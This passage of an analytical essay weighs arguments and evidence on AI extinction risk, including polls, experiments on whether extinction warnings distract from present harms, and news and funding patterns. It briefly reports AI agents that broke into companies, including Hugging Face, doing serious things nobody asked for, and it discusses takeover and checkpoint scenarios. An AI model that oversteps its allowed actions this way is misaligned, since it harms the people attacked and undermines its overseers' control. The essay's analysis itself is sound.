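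The comparison with the Roomba overlooks how much more harm AI systems can now do. A vacuum cleaner that games its instructions leaves some dust on the floor, but when a system that can break into companies does the same, the consequences depend on how careful its owner is, and several owners are racing one another. Still, breaking into a company is very far from exterminating humanity, and Ball is entitled to ask for more evidence. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to this incident. It supports the claim that AI systems sometimes do serious things nobody asked for, but the steps from there to extinction are still supported only by argument.

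### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that people who demand proof of the danger misplace the burden of proof. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) sets out the rule behind his earlier objection to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial on AI and doomsday: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it.

In hospitals and criminal courts, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. An emergency room examines many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price, who takes both examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas, argues that wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be the worst mistake of all, so people who want to set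 the risk aside need a far better case than people who want to examine it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied them, had warned of such a catastrophe six months before. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to go ahead. Thiokol's managers agreed with them at first, but gave way after NASA officials objected. "When do you want me to launch—next April?" one official asked. NASA's management was aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

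The engineers had no large trials to prove their point, and a demand for proof would have silenced them. Price admits that they had an advantage over AI researchers, because they had worked on the system they were worried about. Nobody has yet worked on a superintelligence. He does not mention that the two cases also differ in the effects of delay. NASA could have waited for warmer weather with very little harm, whereas a long delay to AI might also delay new medicines.

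Price then asks what level of safety we should want from AI, and suggests that of commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day. If three flights a year end in a serious accident, the rate is roughly one in ten million. He proposes this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out our species. It is crude partly because a flight is a natural unit and AI has no equivalent. One chance in ten million per model would be a very different standard from one in ten million per century. The figure also describes only how much risk we should tolerate, so it doesn't help us estimate how much risk there is.

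How much the probability matters becomes clear with some arithmetic. Suppose that 8 billion lives are at stake and that some measure, perhaps a better way of testing models, would cut the risk by 1%. A risk of 1% would then fall to 0.99%. The expected number of lives saved is:

lives at stake × probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed

For a 1% risk this gives 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.01, or 800,000 lives, and for a one-in-a-million risk it gives 80.

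| Probability of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by cutting it by 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% (Hubinger's minimum, for the next decade) | 8 million |
| 1% | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in a million | 80 |
| 1 in 10 million (Price's airline standard) | 8 |

These figures are averages. The measure would almost certainly save nobody, with a very small chance of saving everyone. Even so, 80 lives are worth something, and a city would be proud to save that many people by redesigning its junctions. A risk of one in a million would therefore justify some cheap research, but it would hardly justify treating extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics, as the 2023 statement proposed.

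### The objection from tiny probabilities

Reasoning like this can lead to absurd conclusions. In a thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune produced by magic. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the sum until even the minuscule probability that he's telling the truth, multiplied by that sum, exceeds what's in your wallet. You should obviously keep the wallet, so there must be something wrong with letting an enormous stake outweigh any improbability.

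*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, made a version of this objection soon after the 2023 extinction statement. It compares fear of superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no other concern could compete. Richards and colleagues say that if AI researchers reasoned like this, they would want to stop all AI research at once, but most of them carry on working.

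Part of this objection does not apply to the sum in the table, because 8 billion is a finite number and the expected benefit becomes small, as it should, when the probability is low enough. The objection applies more strongly to anyone who also counts all the people who might live in future centuries, since the stakes can then be made almost as large as the mugger's fortune.

Price accepts that someone has to filter out absurd claims, and says we must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of 25 leading researchers interviewed in 2025 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The mugger in Pascal's mugging has no such expert support. Price also argues that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because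 the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny".

Those probabilities are surprisingly hard to reject completely. Hattiangadi and colleagues reject them, so critics will say that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. But suppose you are 99% sure that Hubinger is wrong and the risk is zero, and you allow a 1% chance that his 10% is right. Your estimate should then be 1% of 10%, or 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to 80,000 lives in the table. To get down to one in a million, you would have to be 99.999% sure that he is wrong. Few people can justify that much confidence about a technology that keeps surprising its makers. The same reasoning would let a crank who announced a 10% chance of doom influence your estimate, so it works only if you have some reason to think Hubinger might know what he is talking about.

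Richards and colleagues also point to asteroids. A large one could wipe us out, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing this because a collision is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. This is a good example of keeping a risk in proportion without ignoring it. Astronomers search for dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one to test whether the impact would change its course. Richards and colleagues do not want to end research on extinction from AI either. They object to making the risk a global priority, so the dispute is over how much attention it should get.

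### Waiting for a warning

Richards and colleagues think we can wait because we would see the danger coming. A superintelligence would need automated mines, power stations, shipping and chip factories before it could do without people. They call each major step towards such an economy a checkpoint, where people could notice what was happening and intervene. Robots have improved more slowly than software, so these checkpoints still seem some way off.

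This is more reassuring about the last stages of a catastrophe than about the early ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need robots. If AI came to do most AI research, the change would happen inside a few companies, which often use new models internally before releasing them. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may still disagree after seeing the same new data. CSET concludes that governments should start preparing now.

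A checkpoint is also useful only if someone is watching for it and has decided what to do when AI reaches it. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their models are improving. Sceptics have as much reason as believers to want these figures. If AI's share of the work stopped growing for several years, Hattiangadi and colleagues would have much better evidence for their position than they have today.

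All this supports studying the danger and discussing it with people who can act on what they learn, but it is a weaker argument for alarming the public. The arithmetic above assumed a measure that cuts the risk by 1%. Suppose that frightening headlines instead raised it by 1%, by persuading governments that they had to build superintelligence before their rivals did, as Holden Karnofsky feared. At a 1% risk, the same calculation would give 800,000 expected deaths. Price's rule concerns how seriously to take a risk, so it can't be used to predict whether publicity would raise or lower that risk.

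The rule applies to more than one danger at a time. Hattiangadi and colleagues believe the race to build AGI is itself a threat, because data centres will burn more fossil fuel just when emissions need to fall steeply. They expect AI to use 3% of the world's energy by 2030, and they regard climate change as an existential risk. Anyone persuaded by Price should take this threat seriously too. Price would agree, and says we should care about both short-term and long-term risks, but he concedes that time and money are finite.

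Boisjoly took his warning to managers who had the power to postpone a launch. Most people who saw Coxon's post had no such power, though they could vote, protest or stop reading. Whether such a post makes a catastrophe less likely depends on what those people do next, which we can't learn from an estimate of p(doom), however good.

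## Do warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is partly a claim about how warnings of extinction affect readers, and critics had been making it since at least 2016 without testing it. According to the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, nobody had systematic data on the question until the university's political scientists ran a series of experiments.

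### Three experiments with headlines

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed people news about AI and then asked what worried them. They recruited 10,800 participants in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were American except for 1,500 in Britain.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another group read about the harm AI does now, and a third read about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that no group would react more strongly just because its headlines were livelier.

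Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the outcome, or to be capable of causing it
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened

A person could easily give different answers to the three questions. Someone might be sure that AI can and will produce fake videos of politicians, but think the videos fool hardly anyone. If extinction headlines distract people, the effect would most likely appear in the impact rating. A reader who has just learned about a possible catastrophe has no reason to think deepfakes have become rarer, but may think they matter less.

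The first experiment, in February, measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that their question mixed up likelihood with impact, so in May they measured those two separately. In June they measured all three with a larger group of 4,800 Americans. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, including the distraction hypothesis, which made it harder to pick out interesting results afterwards.

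The extinction headlines clearly affected participants' views, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June, though a ten-point version of the question gave a weaker result. If participants had ignored the headlines, the lack of distraction from present harms would have been very weak evidence that extinction warnings don't distract people.

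The table shows what the same headlines did to people's ratings of present harms. The distraction hypothesis predicts minus signs.

| Measure for present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
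| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05, but with 69 tests, they should expect three or four to fall below that threshold by chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore adjusted their P values upwards to account for the number of tests.

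Six of the seven changes are positive, and one of those is significant even after the adjustment. In February, people who had read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than the control group did. Perhaps a frightening story about AI makes people warier of AI in general.

### The result that leaned towards distraction

The exception is the impact rating in May, which fell by 0.42 points. Its adjusted P value misses the usual threshold by a thousandth, but the threshold is a convention, and so small a miss is a poor reason to ignore the result. This is also the measure on which a critic should have expected a fall. The same participants rated present harms as slightly more likely, if anything, so they had not forgotten about them. They may have felt that a harm such as a biased loan decision mattered less after reading about extinction.

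The fall did not recur in June, when the impact rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11. The June experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement about present harms, whereas in May each rated a single statement picked at random. Based on the published P value, the June result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Averaging the two experiments gives a fall of only about 0.15 points, which could well be due to chance. Half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so an effect that exists only in Britain would also fit the figures, though there is no obvious reason to expect one.

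Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and they thought present harms were more likely. This was true even of participants who had just read about extinction.

Participants rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, about as highly as the impact of present harms. It seems more likely that many of them gave a high rating to anything that sounded bad than that they considered a threat to the whole species no more significant than misinformation. If so, the impact question is a crude measure, and we can learn less than we would like from either the fall in May or its absence in June.

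### What the experiments leave open

The paper's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract", but in the text Hoes and Gilardi say more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. The careful claim is more reliable because the experiments tested fairly mild exposure to extinction warnings. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately. Months of such headlines might distract people even if a few minutes of them do not, and the effects the experiments did find may have faded within hours.

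The ratings also let participants give full marks to both extinction and bias, whereas a person has only one vote and a limited amount of money to donate. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their paper focuses on the ratings. The experiments also couldn't show whether stories about extinction displace other stories on a real front page.

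People who answer surveys on Prolific probably spend more time online than most, and may already have had firmer opinions about AI. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and gender, but that does not solve this problem. A bigger problem is that they finished their fieldwork in June 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A headline rewritten by ChatGPT is also a much weaker warning than a researcher resigning from Anthropic and explaining why on television.

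The experiments are strong evidence against the crude form of the distraction hypothesis, in which a reminder of extinction is enough to make people dismiss all other concerns. In the University of Zurich release, Gilardi concludes from this that public discussion should not be "either-or". That is good advice about how people should talk, but the experiments measured only how they respond.

### What Americans said in the autumn of 2026

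Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments since Jacob Coxon's resignation, but several pollsters have asked Americans about AI. Three weeks after he resigned, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so.

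The second answer covers both present and future harms, since a scammer who uses AI today and a terrorist who uses it to design a virus next decade are both humans using AI to harm humanity. It shows that more people fear the users than the machines, but not whether they care more about present harms. Still, the figures imply that at least a quarter of adults are concerned about human survival and also more worried about what people will do with AI, so fear of extinction has evidently not stopped them from worrying about human misuse.

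The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked a more useful pair of questions in a poll published on 8 October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. If both figures are close to 80%, at least roughly six in ten adults must have rated both that highly.

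The reporters' interviewees included Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main worry about AI is losing his job, and he can already picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate. He later brings up *The Terminator*, and seems to have no trouble holding both worries at once.

However, questions like these let people call everything important. When the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made voters choose between economic disruption and AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards economic disruption. In March 2026, before the resignation, the polling company YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned about some technology ending the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

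People can also worry about something without giving it priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, and only about 2% thought it likely and listed AI. The 6% covers every kind of concern about AI, including jobs and deepfakes. If anything was distracting these voters from AI's present harms, it was mostly issues unrelated to AI.

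### How the wording changes the answer

Surveys have put the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI at a quarter, a half and three-quarters, largely because the questions differed.

In April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That August, WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) reported another YouGov poll in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. The higher figures reflect the wording of the question, not a sharp rise in fear over one summer, because "could someday pose a threat" is much easier to agree with than "will cause the end". Quinnipiac's question, about systems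 that "could potentially threaten human survival", is closer to the August wording.

The British firm Public First asked the question differently again, in a poll of 2,064 American adults for *Politico* that began five days after Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. News reports rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds. That total depends heavily on the people who chose "moderate", and it is unclear what they meant by it. Some may have meant a probability of 30%, and others may have wanted an answer from the middle of the list.

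| Pollster and date | Sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Public First for *Politico*, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
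| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

None of these figures measures fear very well. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the *Politico* poll as evidence of terror, though the pollsters had asked how large the risk was. Many voters in The Argument's survey thought extinction was likely but do not seem to have been terrified.

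YouGov has done the most to test how its own questions affect the answers. After people complained that its first poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction, it ran a second with 1,000 adult US citizens. This time it left that phrase until later, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and asked about eight other possible causes. Again, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Even the lowest-ranked cause, an alien invasion, concerned 25%.

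The second poll also showed a mistake in people's reasoning. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending for any reason, and only 43% were at least somewhat concerned. But 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, even though that is only one of the ways it could end. Naming a cause seems to help people imagine the outcome, and every poll about extinction from AI names the cause. The figures for AI are therefore probably higher than a less direct question would produce.

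The answers a poll offers also affect its results. Public First asked people whether AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce risks, or whether they should continue because of the benefits. Pausing was chosen by 48% and continuing by 31%. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four answers, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred slowing down. Many of the people who chose a pause in the first poll would probably have been content with a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, similarly summarised its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents to the CBS poll also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

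The wording of a poll question sometimes hardly matters. In April 2023, YouGov asked about a six-month pause in three ways. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it gave only the supporters' arguments and 60% when it gave both sides'. Answers about how fast AI is advancing also depended little on whether people could say they were unsure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 63% said "too quickly" and 16% said they were not sure. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, nearly everyone gave an opinion, and 64% said "too fast". People who would otherwise have said they were unsure seem to have spread across the other answers.

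### Comparing polls over time

Comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster is the safest way to look for a change. YouGov has asked several times about AI ending the human race. The share of respondents who were concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November, in a poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). Concern was highest just after the pause letter and lower in the quieter years that followed, as you would expect if it follows the news. But the June poll had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so part of the rise from March to June could be chance.

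Concern about several other harms rose over the same three months. The share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the shares very concerned about dependence on technology, human creativity and face-to-face contact each rose by five points. If attention to extinction reduced attention to present harms, concern about the two should have moved in opposite directions. The exception was jobs. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31%. Extinction talk is hard to blame for this drop, since fear of extinction seems to have been fairly low for part of that period.

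Concerns can rise together for many reasons, though. People may have been growing more negative about AI in general, perhaps because they were seeing more of it at work or in their children's homework. They might have become even more worried about deepfakes if nobody had mentioned extinction. Polls can't show how Americans' concerns would have changed without the warnings, so the Zurich experiments are stronger evidence of the warnings' effect than even many polls.

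YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. President Trump had dismissed the danger, which may explain why his supporters did not become more worried. Liberals are a useful test because they are also the people most likely to care about AI's present harms, and they don't appear to have become less concerned about those harms as their worry about extinction grew. In the poll by the Associated Press and NORC, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to limit AI's environmental damage. In another September survey, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared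 with 29% of Republicans.

Quinnipiac's polls come closest to comparing opinion before and after Coxon's post. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. At the end of September the figure was 53%. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs had also grown before the warnings, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

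We don't know whether discontent stopped growing just when the warnings reached everyone, as a critic could argue, because nearly six months passed between the two polls and the warnings filled only the last three weeks. The two-point fall is also too small to mean much, and Quinnipiac University Poll describes the figure as little changed. If tens of millions of people had suddenly stopped minding what AI was doing to their daily lives, the drop should have been larger.

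### Which warnings move people

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have concluded that they should talk to the public about other subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want voters to demand rules that would reduce both the most extreme risks of AI and the ordinary ones. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

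They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. After 15 rounds, a typical respondent had seen each message three or four times. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. It prevents people from calling everything important, because they have to choose one message over three others.

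Messages about jobs did best on average, and all three messages about children also did well. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It ranked slightly higher, in fourth place, among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so the idea of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. They also engage more readily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, such as those affecting jobs or children, than with extinction, which nobody has lived through. These explanations are plausible, but they come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit to having no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

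Trippenbach and colleagues also address a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which frightened Americans about nuclear war, a threat to humanity that no viewer had experienced. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, the appeal of a warning can change after an event provides an example. The break-in at Hugging Face, nine months after the survey, may have been such an event.

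The ranking has other limits. It is relative, so the least compelling of the 18 messages could still have persuaded many people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The average for mental health was low mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real. Choosing a message on a screen is also much easier than acting on it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected the threat to those jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme may therefore not lead many people to protest either.

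The result still makes one version of the distraction hypothesis less plausible. If people forced to choose find jobs and children more compelling than extinction, warnings about extinction are unlikely to have taken up all their concern. The result also suggests that these warnings fail to move the public, a complaint campaigners should take more seriously than the usual one about distraction.

### An evening at Harvard

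A longer and more personal warning can change minds, at least in the short term. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard about the danger of superintelligence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

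The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40% to 60% range before the talk to the 60% to 80% range afterwards. The average rose by less, from about 50% to 57%, because most people did not change their answer. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

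Most of the change in estimates came from people who were new to the subject. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Perhaps the experts had heard the arguments before and found Kestin's objections more interesting, but two people are too few to show a trend. If newcomers are generally the easiest to persuade, that may help explain why Coxon's post affected television audiences so much while people who followed the subject found little new in it.

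This was a very unusual audience. Its members had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, compared with 70% of 1,001 American voters polled in July 2023 and only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The results also leave out half of the roughly 180 people at the talk, who did not complete both surveys. Those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with an author they had just listened to for an hour, even anonymously. Soares himself helped write up the findings.

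Agreement that the risk should be a global priority started at 93%, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96%. Nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted until the following week. Kestin and Soares also did not ask about present harms, so we don't know whether the newcomers who became more worried about extinction became less worried about harms such as losing their jobs.

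## Do such warnings steer news coverage, laws and money away from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that worry about extinction weakens people's worry about present harms. But institutions are less able to attend to both, because newspapers have limited front-page space, and legislatures and foundations have limited time and money.

But when space is short, a story about superintelligence might replace either one about biased software or a review of a new phone. It might even lead an editor to hire a second AI reporter, who then has time to cover both superintelligence and bias. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 stories about AI in one month, 10 of them on present harms, and 60 the next month, 15 of them on present harms. The share of stories on present harms has halved while their number has risen by half, so a critic and a defender of the warnings could each cite a true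 figure.

A decline in attention to present harms might have causes other than talk of existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, splits the distraction hypothesis into claims that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies to frame discussion around the future. It then examines whether the talk causes each effect. For example, companies also commonly lobby to regulate themselves in industries that aren't thought to pose an existential risk. The paper also argues that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulating AI now, because it adds to the list of things that could go wrong.

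### The visibility gap

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the charge against governments in detail. Most of the team worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the hypothetical ones influential governments discuss. Their main examples are the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023 and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 group of rich democracies drew up guidance for AI developers.

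One review of the documented risks and harms of large AI models covered 167 papers. Of these, 64 came from following the references in papers already known and 114 from searching databases, with 11 found both ways. The review sorted the harms into 14 categories and three levels: individuals, society and the biosphere (pollution, for example). Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination.

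This measures only one side of the gap. For the other side, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues make an argument about the summit and the G7 process but give no comparable count of agenda items. Their collection of papers also started from work on algorithmic harms, so it was likely to contain much about bias, and they acknowledge that they did not intend it as a systematic review.

Such a gap can also exist without any displacement. The summit's organisers chose to discuss the most capable models, much as the organisers of a conference on heart disease choose to leave out cancer. The omission does damage only if no other forum covers what was left out. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues themselves attribute the gap to a convergence of power, private interests and geopolitics, all of which would have shaped the agenda even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

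### What the news covered

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which AI risks appeared in online news in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched for 40 AI-related terms in English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and managed to download 31,252 articles. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 12,385 that described harm from AI. These came from 105 outlets, nearly two-thirds of them American.

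GPT-4o also sorted each harm into one of seven categories from a repository of AI risks compiled at MIT. Allaham and colleagues had sorted a random sample of 300 harms by hand, and GPT-4o's labels mostly matched theirs. Adding up their counts for the six countries gives the following ranking.

| Category of risk | What it includes | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power, pollution | 36% |
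| Malicious actors and misuse | Scams, propaganda, cyberattacks, weapons | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased decisions, hateful content | 20% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability | 19% |
| Misinformation | False answers, a polluted supply of information | 19% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data, systems open to attack | 15% |
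| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of human autonomy | 9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several risks. Extinction has no row of its own. An article about AI taking over would normally count under system safety, along with articles about chatbots that don't work, and an article about AI-designed bioweapons would count under misuse, along with articles about scams. But even if every system safety article had been about a takeover, takeover articles would have been only about half as common as those on jobs, inequality and the environment.

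Stories about takeover therefore did not displace all other coverage in these outlets. The scholars who told Chubb and colleagues in 2020 that such stories were dominant may have been thinking of films as well as newspapers. Allaham and colleagues also find that the news emphasizes tangible social harms more than the academic papers behind the MIT repository do.

The category names can mislead, though. Right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination in 36% of their articles, compared with 25% for left-leaning ones, but some of the right-leaning articles complained that an image generator had shown the founding fathers as people of colour, or that chatbots favoured leftists. Kate Crawford meant a different kind of discrimination when she wrote about courtroom software. On system safety, the right-leaning outlets emphasised human extinction, while the left-leaning ones emphasised weak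 safeguards. So at least some of the extinction stories ran in outlets that were unlikely to have used the space to investigate racist policing software.

Allaham and colleagues did not set out to test the distraction hypothesis, and their totals can't show whether it is true. They missed most articles behind paywalls, and they counted a paragraph on an inside page the same as a front-page story. More importantly, they report one figure for the whole period. If stories about discrimination had made up 30% of the coverage before the open letters of 2023 and 15% afterwards, the average could still have been 20%. Sorting the same articles by month could show whether such a drop occurred.

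### Who gets the money

Nobody seems to publish comparable funding figures for AI safety and AI ethics, and most of the available numbers come from funders' announcements. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, invited applications for about $40 million in technical research grants, which it planned to award over five months. In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, which covers protecting democracy, workers and civil rights. In October 2025 a similar group launched Humanity AI, which promised $500 million over five years.

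These figures make a poor comparison, although they suggest that present harms are better funded. The $40 million was for one round of research grants from one funder. The $500 million is a pledge by ten funders, and it covers art and education as well as the harms AI does. Companies also spend money on safety without publishing comparable accounts, and much of that work is also product development, since customers want a model that follows instructions. Similarly, a university may pay a computer scientist to study fairness without anyone recording the salary as spending on AI ethics.

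Even better totals would not show where the money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has given heavily to global health. Without its concern about advanced AI, it might well have spent the money on more mosquito nets rather than on AI ethics research. It is more plausible that concern about advanced AI takes money from work on present harms when a funder has set aside a fixed sum for AI. A university with one new post in AI policy can hire someone who studies loss of control over AI or someone who studies welfare algorithms, but usually not both.

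The timing of the 2023 announcement suggests that attention to extinction risk can also help work on present harms. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, announced the $200 million in London on the day the AI Safety Summit opened. The foundations had presumably been planning it for months, but the summit gave them an audience.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

That summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress, told the prime minister in an open letter that it was a missed opportunity. They objected that it concentrated on speculative dangers and shut out the workers and communities already affected by AI.

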